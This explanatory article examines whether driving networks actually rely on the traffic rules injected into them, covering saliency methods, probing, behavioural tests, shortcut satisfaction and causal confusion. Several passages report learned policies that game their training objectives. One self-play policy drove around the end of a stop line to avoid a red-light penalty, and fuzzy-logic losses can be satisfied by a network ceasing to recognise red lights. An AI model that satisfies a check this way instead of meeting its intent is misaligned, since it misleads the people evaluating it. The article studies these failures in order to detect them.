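# Using Explanations to Check Whether a Trained Model Follows the Rules and Domain Knowledge It Was Given

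## What does it mean to give a model a rule, and what is a saliency map?

A neural network learns from examples. A network that drives a car takes in camera images and outputs a trajectory, which is the car's path and speed over the next few seconds. Engineers usually train such a network to imitate people. They collect many hours of human driving and adjust the network's internal weights until its trajectories resemble the human ones. If the human drivers stopped at red lights, a network that copies them well will mostly stop too, even though the engineers never gave it any traffic rules.

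Engineers who want more than this can build the rule into the model. This practice is called knowledge injection, and it also covers physical laws and medical expertise. Engineers may then want to check whether the network's decisions depend on what the rule is about, in this case the colour of the light. A common proposal is to use a saliency map, a heatmap over the input image that shows how much each pixel or object contributed to one particular output. If the network brakes because of the light, we would expect the heat to fall on the light.

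### Routes of knowledge injection

In *Harnessing Prior Knowledge for Explainable Machine Learning*, Beckh, Müller and colleagues distinguish four points at which knowledge can enter a learning system: the training data, the range of functions the architecture allows, the learning algorithm and its loss function, and the finished model, whose outputs engineers can check against the knowledge and correct. Research on driving has produced several techniques that fit this scheme.

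The most direct of them changes the loss, the number that measures the network's error and that training tries to lower. Engineers add a term for the rule:

L = L_task + λ·L_rule

Here L_task measures how far the network's trajectory is from the human one, L_rule measures how badly it breaks the rule, and λ sets the weight of L_rule relative to L_task. For the red light, L_rule could be the number of metres the planned trajectory runs past the stop line while the light is red, and zero otherwise. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues, 2022) notes that such terms generally need no labelled examples and can carry knowledge about rare situations that the data do not contain.

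Ye, Lv and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Learning to Explain While Planning*. Their planner is a diffusion model, which starts with a random trajectory and removes noise from it in steps. They fine-tuned it with six rule terms, none of which concerns traffic lights: collision avoidance, lane keeping, the speed limit, physical feasibility, comfort and progress towards the goal. Each rule has a signed quantity z that is positive when the trajectory breaks the rule. For the speed limit, z is the predicted speed minus the permitted speed. A smooth function converts z into a penalty of roughly max(0, z/σ)², where σ is a physical scale for that rule. The penalty stays near zero while the planner obeys the rule and rises quickly once it breaks the rule. They added the weighted penalties to the loss with λ = 0.004. On the hard test split of nuPlan, a benchmark that runs planners in simulation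 on scenes from real traffic, the collision score rose from 86.95 to 92.10 (higher is better), but the progress score fell from 92.65 to 90.07.

That trade-off is typical of a soft constraint. Training lowers the sum of the terms, so the network may still break a rule wherever doing so reduces the imitation term by more than it increases the penalty. A hard constraint, which the network may never break, corresponds to an infinitely large λ, and Wörmann and colleagues describe the special optimisation methods and network layers that engineers use to approximate it. They also note, from work on image segmentation, that if a network never happens to violate a complex constraint during training, the rule term has a gradient of zero and doesn't affect what the network learns. This could happen to a driving network that always reaches red lights at the back of a queue.

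Knowledge can also go into the architecture. *KINS* (Magnini, Ciatto and Omicini, 2022) does this for a DNA classification task. It converts each logical rule into a small module of neurons that computes how true the rule's conditions are for the current input, on a scale from 0 to 1. "And" becomes a minimum, "or" becomes a maximum, and equality becomes one minus the absolute difference. The modules sit beside the ordinary layers and feed into the output. The connections from module to output remain trainable, so training can reduce a rule's influence. The designers intended this, since a rule that holds in general may fail in particular cases. A rule's presence in the architecture therefore doesn't show that it affects the output. For driving, Wörmann and colleagues cite a trajectory predictor with a logic layer that computes a score from a formula about events over time. The score is positive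 exactly when the trajectory satisfies the formula.

Rules can also be applied alongside a network without changing the network itself. In *Plants Don't Walk on the Street*, Adilova, Schulz and colleagues combined the predictions of a network that assigns a class to every pixel of a traffic scene with common-sense rules, such as that an object on a pavement close to a traffic signal is probably a pedestrian. They fitted a weight to each rule from data. One rule, that an object near a traffic sign is more likely to be a pedestrian, received a weight of the order of 0.00001, which effectively removed it. Any improvement belongs to the combined system. A saliency map of the network alone could not reveal the rules, because the network does not contain them.

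Attention guidance influences which parts of the image a network uses. Many current networks compute attention weights, which set how much each patch of the image contributes to later processing. *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models* (2024) describes a loss with two parts, one for the driving action and one for attention. The CARLA driving simulator supplies masks of cars, pedestrians, traffic lights, road signs and lane markings, and the attention loss penalises the statistical distance between the mask and the network's average attention in a chosen layer. An older, cruder technique, in *Human Visual Attention Prediction Boosts Learning & Performance of Autonomous Driving Agents* (2019), multiplies the camera image by a predicted map of human gaze, which blacks out regions a driver would be unlikely to look at. Engineers can also train the network on its explanations, by penalising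 attributions that differ from an expert's.

A model can also be given a rule through its training data. Developers can alter an example in a way that should leave the answer unchanged, such as adding fog, or in a way that should change the answer by a known amount, such as repainting a green light red and replacing the drive-through trajectory with one that ends at the stop line. An early end-to-end driving system was trained on images from side cameras, which looked as though the car had drifted out of its lane, with the steering labels adjusted to bring it back. Simulators can supply events that are too rare or dangerous to record, although Wörmann and colleagues caution that models that do well in simulation can do poorly on real images.

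Engineers can also change how much each existing example counts in training. *RedLight-VLA* (Sai Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a vision-language-action model (VLA), a driving model that is built around a language model, takes in images and text, and outputs a trajectory. Most frames in a driving log show steady cruising, so braking contributes little to the average loss. The method computes the human driver's acceleration from the log and gives examples of hard braking or starting from a standstill up to fifteen times the weight of an ordinary example.

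The same model illustrates auxiliary outputs, extra predictions that the network must make during training alongside the trajectory. Sai Sudhakar and colleagues added three blank slots to the sequence that the language model processes. Small output layers read these slots and predict whether a relevant traffic light is present, whether it is red or green, and where the nearest stop line is. The labels come from existing perception software and include any errors it makes. With reweighting and auxiliary outputs together, the share of red-light cases in which the car overshot the stop line fell modestly, from 7.3% to 6.8%, while false stops at green lights rose from 3.2% to 3.9%. Training forces the slots to encode the state of the light, and the part of the network that produces the trajectory can use this information, but no term in the loss requires it to. *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement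 Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances* (2019) reviews some earlier systems in which engineers built in this dependence by hand, by passing predicted road features to a rule-based controller.

Finally, a developer can give a model a rule through a reward. In reinforcement learning, the model drives in a simulator and receives a score for what happens, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *DriveZero* (2026) reports that a red-light reward cut the rate of red-light violations from 3.88% to 2.03%, but all six aggregate benchmark scores also fell. The nuPlan score does not count red-light violations, so a developer who looked only at the benchmark would have rejected the model that ran fewer red lights.

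### Compliance, representation and reliance

The figures so far all describe compliance, which means that the model's outputs satisfy the rule on the cases tested. Compliance is the easiest property to measure once someone has decided what the rule requires, though that decision can take some care. Wörmann and colleagues point out that a driver may acceptably pass a red light to clear the way for an ambulance, so a test that counts every red light a driver passes as a failure would be wrong in some cases.

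Representation concerns the inside of the network. A model represents the state of the light if that state can be read from its internal activations, the numbers that its layers compute on the way from image to trajectory. The usual instrument is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on the activations to predict, say, "red" or "green". Raw accuracy flatters a probe when one answer is much more common than the other. *When Does Reward Teach State* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning outside driving, therefore uses a corrected score:

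recovery = (acc − maj) / (1 − maj)

where acc is the probe's accuracy on held-out data and maj is the accuracy of always guessing the most frequent state. If the light is green in 70% of frames and the probe is right in 94%, recovery is 0.24/0.30, or 0.8. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes another correction when it probes driving models for the positions of surrounding vehicles. It subtracts the score of an identical probe on the raw input, so that the network gets credit only for information it has made easier to read.

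The goal of knowledge injection is reliance. A model relies on the light if changing the light's state, and nothing else, changes its decision. An engineer can test this on the input by repainting the lamp in an otherwise identical scene and comparing the two trajectories. *When Does Reward Teach State* tests reliance inside the network. It compares a linear probe with an "interventional" one, which edits the activations along the direction that encodes the state and checks whether the chosen action changes as the task's rules predict. The control is an edit of the same size in a random direction, since any large enough disturbance might change the action.

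These properties come apart because a red light seldom occurs alone. *Impact of Traffic Lights on Trajectory Forecasting of Human-driven Vehicles* (2019) compared forecasting models with and without information about the lights, and with and without the vehicle in front. Some of the information about the light reached the forecast through the vehicle in front. That channel failed when there was no such vehicle, when it was far away, or when the light was about to change. A driving network could use the same channel. Suppose that four networks take a test consisting entirely of junctions with a queue at the red light:

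| Behaviour of the network | Compliance | Representation | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes for the light and stops at the line | yes | yes | yes |
| Brakes for the car ahead, though a probe can read the light's colour | yes | yes | no |
| Brakes for the car ahead, and no probe can read the light's colour | yes | no | no |
| Brakes for the light but halts two metres past the line | no | yes | yes |

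Only the last network fails the test, though it is arguably closer to having learned the rule than the two above it in the table. The table has no row for a network that relies on the lamp's colour without representing it, because if repainting the lamp changes the trajectory, it must also change the activations. A linear probe may still be too simple to detect that change. A probe could also score well on "red" in this test set by decoding the stationary queue instead of the lamp's colour.

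### How attribution methods produce a saliency map

Intervening on every object in every scene takes a lot of work, and in real footage it is often impossible to change one thing without changing others. Attribution methods try to estimate from the network itself how much each input feature mattered. They give each feature a score, and a saliency map draws the scores over the image. These methods explain a single number, f(x), computed from an input image x with pixels x₁ to xₙ. For an image classifier, f(x) is the score of one class. For the driving network, it could be the planned deceleration. An explanation is faithful to the extent that its scores match what the output actually depends on. The methods differ in faithfulness and in how much computation they require.

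The **gradient** method, the oldest approach, takes the derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, which measures how much the output would change if pixel i changed very slightly. It requires one forward and one backward pass through the network. The maps tend to be noisy, and they can understate important pixels because of saturation. Once a traffic light is clearly red, making it slightly redder or duller does not change the braking, so its gradient can be close to zero even though the light caused the model to brake. A variant named SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image, which requires a forward and backward pass for each copy.

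**Integrated gradients.** This method deals with saturation by measuring along a path. It starts from a baseline input x′, typically a black image that contains no information, and moves in a straight line to the real image, adding up the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, a sum over several steps replaces the integral, and each step needs a forward and a backward pass. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′). If the network outputs a braking rate of 3 m/s² for the real image and zero for the black one, the pixel scores total 3. The baseline matters because the factor in front of the integral is zero for any pixel that equals its baseline value, so that pixel scores zero however the network uses it. With a black baseline, this applies to the unlit lamps and dark housing of a traffic light. Wörmann and colleagues describe a later method,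 XRAI, that uses both a black and a white baseline and sums the scores over regions of the image.

**Grad-CAM.** Convolutional networks process an image into a stack of coarse grids Aₖ, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of f over each grid to obtain a weight wₖ, and then computes

map = max(0, Σₖ wₖAₖ)

The method needs one forward pass and a backward pass that stops at the last convolutional layer, but the resulting map has low resolution. A network that shrinks its input by a factor of 32 turns an image of 480 by 960 pixels into a grid of 15 by 30 cells, and a distant traffic light is smaller than one cell. Wörmann and colleagues also note that the method cannot tell apart small objects that stand close together. Taking the maximum with zero discards evidence against the output, so the map omits anything in the scene that supported driving on.

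**Layer-wise relevance propagation.** Here the output value itself travels backwards. Each neuron k distributes its relevance Rₖ among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. In the simplest version, neuron j with activation aⱼ and connection weights wⱼₖ receives

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ) · Rₖ

and the total stays the same from layer to layer until it reaches the pixels. One modified backward pass is enough. The method needs access to the network's internals, however, and somebody must choose a propagation rule for each kind of layer.

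**Occlusion**, the simplest method, covers a patch of the image, for example with grey, runs the network again and records how far the output falls. It uses only the network's inputs and outputs, and it needs one forward pass per patch, or 450 passes for the 15 by 30 grid above. RISE, a related method, covers random sets of pixels and averages the masks, weighting each by the output it produced. LIME switches whole regions of similar colour on and off and fits a simple model to the results.

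**Shapley values.** Covering one thing at a time goes wrong when two things are each sufficient. Let the network brake fully (f = 1) if it detects a red light, a stationary car ahead, or both. Covering the light changes nothing, because the car remains, and covering the car changes nothing, because the light remains. Occlusion therefore gives both a score of zero. The Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, averages a feature's contribution over all the combinations of other features that it could join:

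φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|!(n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over the sets of features without i and v(S) is the network's output when only the features in S are present. In the example the light adds 1 when it joins an empty scene and 0 when it joins the car. Its score is ½, and so is the car's. The exact calculation needs the output for every subset, about a million for twenty objects, so practical versions such as SHAP sample the subsets at random. Researchers have also applied the idea to injected knowledge itself. Wörmann and colleagues cite work that treats a knowledge constraint as one of the players and approximates its Shapley value.

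Ye and colleagues also attribute the plan to rules, but they calculate the attribution differently. They take the gradient of each rule's cost with respect to the planned trajectory and call its size the rule's "pressure". A small additional network learns to predict the six pressures while the car drives. They argue, reasonably, that a heatmap over inputs doesn't show which objective shaped the plan. But their reference pressures depend only on the scene and the finished trajectory, so two planners that produced the same trajectory in the same scene would get identical pressures, even if one stopped for the light and the other for the queue. Telling those planners apart requires a method that traces the output back through each planner's network to its inputs.

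### Where the KI Wissen survey places saliency maps

Wörmann and colleagues, who work at car suppliers and research institutes, wrote their survey as part of KI Wissen, a German government-funded project on building knowledge into machine learning. They divide the field into knowledge integration, extraction and conformity. Integration means putting knowledge into a model. Extraction means getting information out of it in a form people can understand, such as symbolic rules or pictures, including saliency maps. Conformity means that the model's behaviour agrees with the knowledge, which can be checked with tools including formal logic, causal analysis and mathematical verification of networks.

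Using a saliency map to check an injected rule applies an extraction tool to conformity, a use the survey discusses only briefly. Most of the methods it lists were made for classifying images. Planners often work on lists of objects, and for them the survey considers methods that can handle tabular data usable. Such a method could estimate how important each object was for the predicted trajectory. The survey adds that "Formally, it could be possible to perform sanity checks" on whether the trajectory complies with a set of rules, but it cites no supporting experiment. This suggestion also conflates compliance with reliance. Checking whether a trajectory complies with a rule requires the trajectory and the rule but no saliency map. The map could help assess reliance by revealing which objects influenced the trajectory, which the survey also proposes.

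Their main reservation, which applies to every method they list, is that a saliency map explains one output for one input, and single observations do not directly generalise. Some researchers have tried to derive global statements from collections of local maps, but a heatmap from one frame at one junction covers only that frame. Beckh and colleagues add that attributions show which part of the input was important but not why, a limit that a larger collection would not remove. A map that highlights the traffic light could come from a network that brakes because the lamp is red, or from one that slows down at every traffic light whatever its colour.

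## Why is it not enough that the model obeys the rule in tests?

A driving model that runs a red light in a test has failed, whatever an explanation of its decision shows. Behavioural tests measure the behaviour that can injure people, and they don't require access to the network's internals. Splitting the results by driving condition can also reveal faults that are not visible in an overall score.

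### What testing by condition can find

In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA on three rules from the UK Highway Code, which cover safe speed, following distance and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists. The model first learned to imitate an automated driver that had collected about 20,000 images in the CARLA simulator. It was then trained with reinforcement learning, in which it proposed four actions for each image. A separate vision-language model labelled the scene with facts such as "wet road", and a logic engine used the labels to determine which rules applied. A simple motion model then projected where each action would take the car. Each applicable rule scored +1 if the projected motion satisfied it and −1 if not. The reward was essentially the average of these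 scores minus the squared difference between the proposed and demonstrated actions.

The test used about 3,600 held-out images. These are the pass rates after imitation alone and after the best of three variants of reinforcement learning:

| Rule and condition | Imitation only | With rule reward |
|---|---|---|
| Safe speed, clear weather or wet road | 100% | 100% |
| Safe speed, poor visibility | 98.4% | 100% |
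| Safe speed, icy road | 43.6% | 100% |
| Following distance | 75–87% | about 2–4 points higher |
| Giving way to pedestrians | 0% | 100% |
| All rules together | 92.9% | 97.6% |

The model had an overall pass rate of 92.9% but never gave way when it should have. Breaking down the pass rate was enough to reveal both this fault and the failure on ice, so no explanation method was needed. Dagda and colleagues attribute the failure on ice to the demonstrations, in which the automated driver did not always obey the rules either. They list only clear and rainy weather for their data collection, so some of the "icy" roads may have been wet roads that the labelling model misclassified.

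It is less clear from the figures why the retrained model gives way. In straight driving, the best variant braked in 38.7% of cases, compared with about 30% for the other two, and accelerated in 4%, compared with about 10%. A car that slows down more often will pass more give-way checks, whether or not it responds to pedestrians. Dagda and colleagues also retrained the model with one rule at a time missing from the reward. Without the give-way rule, give-way violations rose from zero to 6.1%. But they also rose to 5.4% without the speed rule and to 4.4% without the following-distance rule, even though the reward still included the give-way rule. They conclude that each rule mainly teaches its own behaviour, but a general tendency to slow down, which all three rules reward, would explain these numbers at least as well. However, the average throttle error relative to the demonstrations fell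 from 47% to 19%, which would be unlikely if the car were braking indiscriminately. An engineer could distinguish the two explanations by removing the pedestrian from the image and checking whether the car still brakes.

Passing the test also means less here because the same labelling model and logic engine produced both the training reward and the test verdicts. When the labelling model misses a pedestrian, the give-way rule stays inactive, so ignoring that pedestrian is neither penalized in training nor counted as a violation in the test. The violation percentages also seem to have different denominators. For following distance, the best variant's average score of 0.80 on a scale from −1 to +1 implies violations in 10% of the frames where the rule applied, but the figure in the retraining experiment is 5.9%. The 6.1% for giving way may therefore be a share of all frames, in which case the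 rate could be much higher among frames with someone to give way to.

### Inputs that a policy receives but may not use

A model cannot rely on a traffic light's colour unless it can detect it, so engineers might start by supplying that information. *DriveZero* compares policies (networks that choose the car's actions) with and without the state of the traffic lights as an input. The light input raised the score in all six nuPlan settings, by between 0.29 and 1.86 points. Neither policy received a reward for stopping at red, and nuPlan does not score it, so the input must have helped in some other way, perhaps by indicating when other traffic was about to move. The policy with the 3.88% violation rate, which counts only scenes where the recorded human driver complied, also had this input but no red-light reward. It probably used the input, but not reliably to obey the rule.

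The evidence that the policy probably used the light input has two limits. *DriveZero* reports two policies with the light input and no red-light reward, in separate tables, and they differ by 3.5 points in one of the six settings. That difference is larger than any of the gains from the input, so some of the gains may be ordinary variation between training runs. Comparing two separately trained policies also shows only whether the information was useful during training, not whether one finished policy depends on it.

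In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen tested a finished policy directly. In self-play, copies of one network drive all the moving cars in a simulator and learn from rewards, without human examples. The policy trained on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, and its inputs included the position of every stop line, but no reward depended on those lines. The developers treat them as give-way lines because give-way signs are much more common in Tartu than stop signs.

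Sisask and colleagues built 63 scenarios in which one car approached a junction or roundabout on the main road and another approached on a side road with a stop line. The cars would have collided if both had kept their speed. There were no collisions, so the policy would have passed a test that counted only crashes. But the car on the side road gave way in only 41% of the scenarios. The researchers then hid the stop lines from the policy and reran the scenarios. This changed which car gave way in only one scenario, where the car on the side road gave way only after its stop line was hidden. The experiment therefore gave no evidence that the policy used the stop lines. The cars seem to have avoided collisions by reacting to each other's movements.

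The same policy drove on CARLA's benchmark routes, where it often failed to stop at stop signs. Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 117 such violations. In 62% of them there was no other vehicle at the junction, or none that the car had to respond to. In 24% the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign, and in the remaining 14% it created a dangerous situation. A developer who tested only at busy junctions would have recorded many stops and could easily have concluded that the policy had learned what a stop sign means.

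Whether a model passes can also depend on how the tester words the rule. When a pedestrian was walking over a crosswalk, the policy stopped before the crosswalk in 14% of scenarios, drove across behind the pedestrian in 71% and in front of the pedestrian in 15%. Sisask and colleagues count both stopping and driving behind the pedestrian as yielding, so the policy yielded in 85% of scenarios. If the rule required the car to stop, the policy would have complied in 14%.

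Hiding the stop lines was easy because this policy takes its map as a list of line segments, and the researchers could delete the ones that represented stop lines. Changes to camera footage are rarely this clean.

### Satisfying a rule by denying its condition

Sisask and colleagues also found a policy that satisfied its red-light rule in the wrong way. The training penalty applied whenever a car crossed a stop line while the light was red, but each line spanned only the lane entering the junction. The policy sometimes avoided the penalty by moving into the oncoming lane and driving around the end of the line. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they reviewed in CARLA. They could see it because CARLA defines a violation differently, whereas a test that reused the training definition would have recorded compliance. CARLA also counted cars that had already crossed the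 line when the light changed, which the training rule did not penalize, and these made up most of the other violations.

A rule in the loss function offers similar ways out. To add "if the light is red, the car stops" to a loss, engineers need a version of "if" that works with degrees of confidence. Fuzzy logic, which replaces true and false with values between 0 and 1, supplies several. Let a be the network's confidence that the light is red and b its confidence that the car should stop. One common formula for the truth of "red implies stop" is

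truth = 1 − a + ab

Suppose the light is red, and the network has a = 0.9 and b = 0.2. The truth of the rule is 1 − 0.9 + 0.18 = 0.28, so the rule term pushes the network to change. Raising b to 0.9 would bring the truth to 0.91, and the car would stop. But the network could also keep b at 0.2 and lower a to 0.2, so that it no longer classifies the light as red. The truth is then 1 − 0.2 + 0.04 = 0.84, and the car still drives through.

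Training pushes b up and a down, since both changes reduce the loss, which is 1 − truth, or a(1 − b). The loss falls at a rate of a as b rises and at a rate of 1 − b as a falls. Here a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, so these rates are 0.9 and 0.8. If the two values could move freely in proportion to these rates, a² − (1 − b)² would stay constant. Then b would reach 1, as intended, but a would have dropped to about 0.41. Starting from a = 0.7 and b = 0.2, a would reach zero first and leave b at about 0.61. The pressure to raise b, and so to stop, also weakens as a falls, because it equals a.

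In a real network, a and b share weights, and other parts of the loss also constrain them. The imitation term keeps b close to what human drivers did. Labels for the state of the light, such as those RedLight-VLA uses, keep a close to the truth. Engineers often use a rule because they lack such labels, and without them a is easier to change than b. A test that takes the colour of the light from the simulator will detect the resulting failure to stop. But if the developer calculates compliance from the network's own a and b, the score will improve as the network gets worse at recognising red lights.

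Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed this effect with handwritten digits in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*. They removed the label from every 6 in the training data and instead gave the networks the rule that if an image turned by 180 degrees is a 9, then the image is a 6. They compared five existing ways of turning such a rule into a loss. On the sixes in the test set, the resulting networks satisfied the rule between 44.2% and 97.0% of the time, compared with 27.4% for a network trained without it. But none of the networks trained with the rule classified any 6 correctly. They satisfied the rule by not classifying the upside-down 6 as a 9. The network that satisfied the rule 97.0% of the time was also less accurate over all digits than the one trained without it (85.5% against 89.4%).

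Li and colleagues call this "shortcut satisfaction". To remedy it, they first rewrite "P implies Q" as "not P, or Q" and give each half a weight. Training adjusts the weights for each image, so that the network can satisfy the rule through the half that fits the image. The network then classified 97.7% of the sixes and 98.8% of all digits correctly. On a second set of digits from a different source, it still classified 75.2% of the sixes correctly.

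Li and colleagues could detect the shortcut because their network had outputs for both halves of the rule. They could give it the rotated image and check whether it output "9". A driving network that outputs only a trajectory has no output for "the light is red". If it has learned the wrong condition for applying the rule, an engineer has to find that out from the trajectories or by examining the network's internals.

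### The right action from the wrong concept

*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes trivial satisfaction of this kind from a reasoning shortcut, in which the network does apply the rule, but with concepts that mean something other than what the rule's author intended. Researchers have studied reasoning shortcuts mainly in neuro-symbolic models, where a neural network first converts an image into concepts such as "red light" and "pedestrian", and a logic layer then derives the action from those concepts and the given rules. The logic layer can guarantee that the action follows from the concepts, but not that the concepts are right, and usually only the actions have labels.

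*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) analysed how such models reach high accuracy with unintended concepts, and concluded that this casts doubt on whether existing neuro-symbolic systems can be trusted. A standard test case is BDD-OIA, a collection of frames from driving videos. Each frame has labels for four actions (move forward, stop, turn left, turn right) and for 21 yes-or-no concepts that explain them (*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, 2024). One rule is that the car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, so a model that mistakes pedestrians for red lights will still stop for every pedestrian.

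*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) examines a simplified version of this task with three concepts: green light, red light and pedestrian. It describes three faulty models that always predict the right action. When there is a pedestrian or a red light, the first model predicts a pedestrian, the second predicts a red light, and the third divides its confidence between the two.

A simplified case without the green light shows how many such models there could be. A red light and a pedestrian can each be present or absent, which gives four possible situations. When neither is present, the model must report neither, or it would stop without cause. In each of the other three situations, it can report a red light, a pedestrian or both, and the rule still gives "stop". That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways of translating scenes into concepts. All 27 produce the right action in every situation,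 but only one identifies the concepts correctly. More examples of the same kind would not help, because the count already assumes that all four situations occur.

The error matters once someone uses the concepts for a different purpose. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a vehicle that may cross red lights in an emergency. Engineers would change the rule for red lights but not the one for pedestrians. A model that reports pedestrians as red lights would then drive at people on the crossing, and no test under the old rules could have revealed this.

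Adding emergency drives to the training data would partly fix the problem in this example. In an emergency, a red light alone no longer requires a stop, so the model would have to report pedestrians correctly in all four situations. It would also have to recognise a red light with no pedestrian present. Only 4 of the 27 translations would remain, and they would differ only in whether the model reports a red light when a pedestrian is there. This is multitask learning, one of several remedies that Bortolotti and colleagues review. Others change the loss or the architecture so that concepts which look different stay separate. Bortolotti and colleagues also provide a program that counts the possible shortcuts for a set of rules before training. But they consider only one method generally reliable, which is to train the model on labels for the concepts themselves, and such labels are seldom available.

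Where labels do exist, they may not mean what their names suggest. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) shows two BDD-OIA frames in which pedestrians are crossing the road. In one frame, the annotators marked "pedestrian" because the people were the reason the car stopped. In the other, the light was also red, and the annotators left "pedestrian" unmarked because they treated the light as the reason. A model that learned these labels perfectly would stop reporting pedestrians at red lights, while one that detected every pedestrian would score lower.

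It is less clear how far this applies to networks without a logic layer. Bortolotti and colleagues point out that reasoning shortcuts are not well defined for a network that goes straight from image to action, since it contains no explicit rules. But they note that an internal filter in such a network could respond to both red traffic lights and pedestrians without distinguishing them. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) reports a different weakness in vision-language models fine-tuned to predict actions directly from images in SDD-OIA, a synthetic counterpart of BDD-OIA. Fine-tuning helped the models recognise objects in images unlike those in training, but they struggled to learn the driving rules that connect objects to actions.

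### Causal confusion

Imitation learning has a related problem that doesn't involve logical rules. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), by Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine, describes a car with a dashboard indicator that lights up whenever the driver brakes. If a network learns to drive from video that includes the dashboard, it can learn to brake when the indicator is on and ignore the road, because the indicator predicts braking almost perfectly. The network will do very well on recorded drives, where the human driver's braking turns the indicator on. When the network drives the car itself, nobody brakes first, so the indicator stays dark and the car doesn't stop. A network that never saw the dashboard would have had to learn from the road, so in this case the extra information makes the driving worse.

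To fix this, they trained a policy that could work with different subsets of its inputs. They then found the right subset by intervention, either asking an expert what to do in selected situations or letting the policy act and measuring how well it did. More recordings would not have been enough, because the indicator is on whenever the driver brakes in all of them.

Felipe Codevilla and colleagues found a version of this in driving networks the same year, in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. Driving logs contain many frames in which the car is stopped at a red light and is still stopped in the next frame. A network that receives the car's speed as an input can learn that a stopped car should stay stopped, and then fail to pull away when it should. Later work extended the concern to networks that receive several recent frames, because those frames reveal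 the previous action and the network can repeat it.

Results from any test on recorded data call for caution. The VLA of Dagda and colleagues receives the car's speed and other telemetry as text, and its test images come from drives by the automated driver. In some of these images, that driver may already have been slowing down for the pedestrian, so the telemetry could reveal the correct action. Dagda and colleagues leave tests in which the model drives the simulated car itself to future work.

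Reinforcement learning in a simulator removes this clue, because the policy has to start braking on its own, but the general problem remains. Sisask and colleagues trained their policy entirely this way, without human driving to copy, and its behaviour at junctions still followed the other cars and showed no sign of depending on the stop lines.

### What an explanation would have to add

Behavioural tests, including tests by condition and tests with an input hidden, revealed most of the failures above, so one response is to test more. If engineers could test every relevant situation, they would not need to know why the model acts as it does. But the 21 concepts of BDD-OIA alone allow about two million combinations, and its test set has 4,500 frames. Many of the combinations cannot occur (a light is not red and green at once), and many others don't matter. Even so, anyone who approves a model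 because it passed such a test is predicting that it will behave the same way in situations nobody tested.

The prediction that a model will also obey a rule outside the tests is more credible if its decision depends on what the rule is about. To help check this, an explanation would have to differ between a network that brakes for the red light and one that brakes for the cars queued at it, even though both pass the test. It should also lead to a prediction that can turn out to be wrong. For example, if a saliency map attributes the braking to the car ahead, it predicts that the network will run a red light at an empty junction, which an engineer can test in a simulator. The map would save effort by narrowing a very large number of possible situations to the few worth simulating.

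Detecting a reasoning shortcut requires more than knowing which part of the image the model relied on. If a model stops for a pedestrian because it has classified the person as a red light, its saliency map would probably highlight the pedestrian, as a traffic expert would want. A sound model's map could look the same. To tell the two models apart, an engineer would need to know what each had classified the person as, or test them under a rule that treats pedestrians and red lights differently.

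## How is a rule turned into a test on a saliency map?

A saliency map can be evidence about a rule only if someone has decided beforehand what the map should look like when the network follows that rule. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024), in *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, warn that comparing the highlighted area with the one a person expects often leads to confirmation bias. A map of a busy junction is likely to have some heat near the traffic light, so an engineer who hopes to find heat there probably will.

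### From the rule to a prediction

For the rule "stop at a red light", the check could run as follows:

1. Name the inputs that the rule mentions. Here they are the colour of the lamp and whatever determines that this light applies to the car's lane, such as an arrow on the road.
2. Choose scenes in which the rule applies, and match each one with a scene in which it doesn't. The closest match is the same image with the lamp repainted green. Some scenes should have no queue, because otherwise nothing separates the light from the stationary cars.
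3. Write down which output the map will explain, where the attribution should fall in each scene, and which result would count against the network. The prediction should also cover rival regions, such as the car ahead.
4. Compute the maps, using a method and settings fixed in advance.
5. Score each map against the regions from step 3.
6. Do the same for a control model, which had the same architecture, data and training but no rule.
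7. Change the input that the rule mentions, and nothing else, and see whether the decision changes as predicted.

The third step involves choices that are easy to miss, such as which output the map should explain. In the green-light scenes, a sound network plans almost no deceleration, so a map explaining the planned deceleration divides up a quantity close to zero, and percentages of it mean little. Explaining the planned speed would be better for those scenes.

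The region also needs a definition. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) built a benchmark from 10,000 computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes, with questions for a network to answer. For "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" only one object matters, and they could mark its pixels automatically. For the harder questions, many of which involve counting or comparing objects, they found no unique way to define the relevant objects, so they made three masks for each question. One question is about the objects that are the same size as a small brown sphere. The narrowest mask covers only the sphere. The next adds the other small objects, and the broadest also adds a large shiny cylinder, because one step in finding the sphere is to pick out everything shiny.

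The red-light rule is similarly open to interpretation. The region could be the lit lamp, the whole housing, or the housing plus the stop line and the lane arrow. A network could score badly on the first and well on the last, so the tester has to choose the region before seeing the maps.

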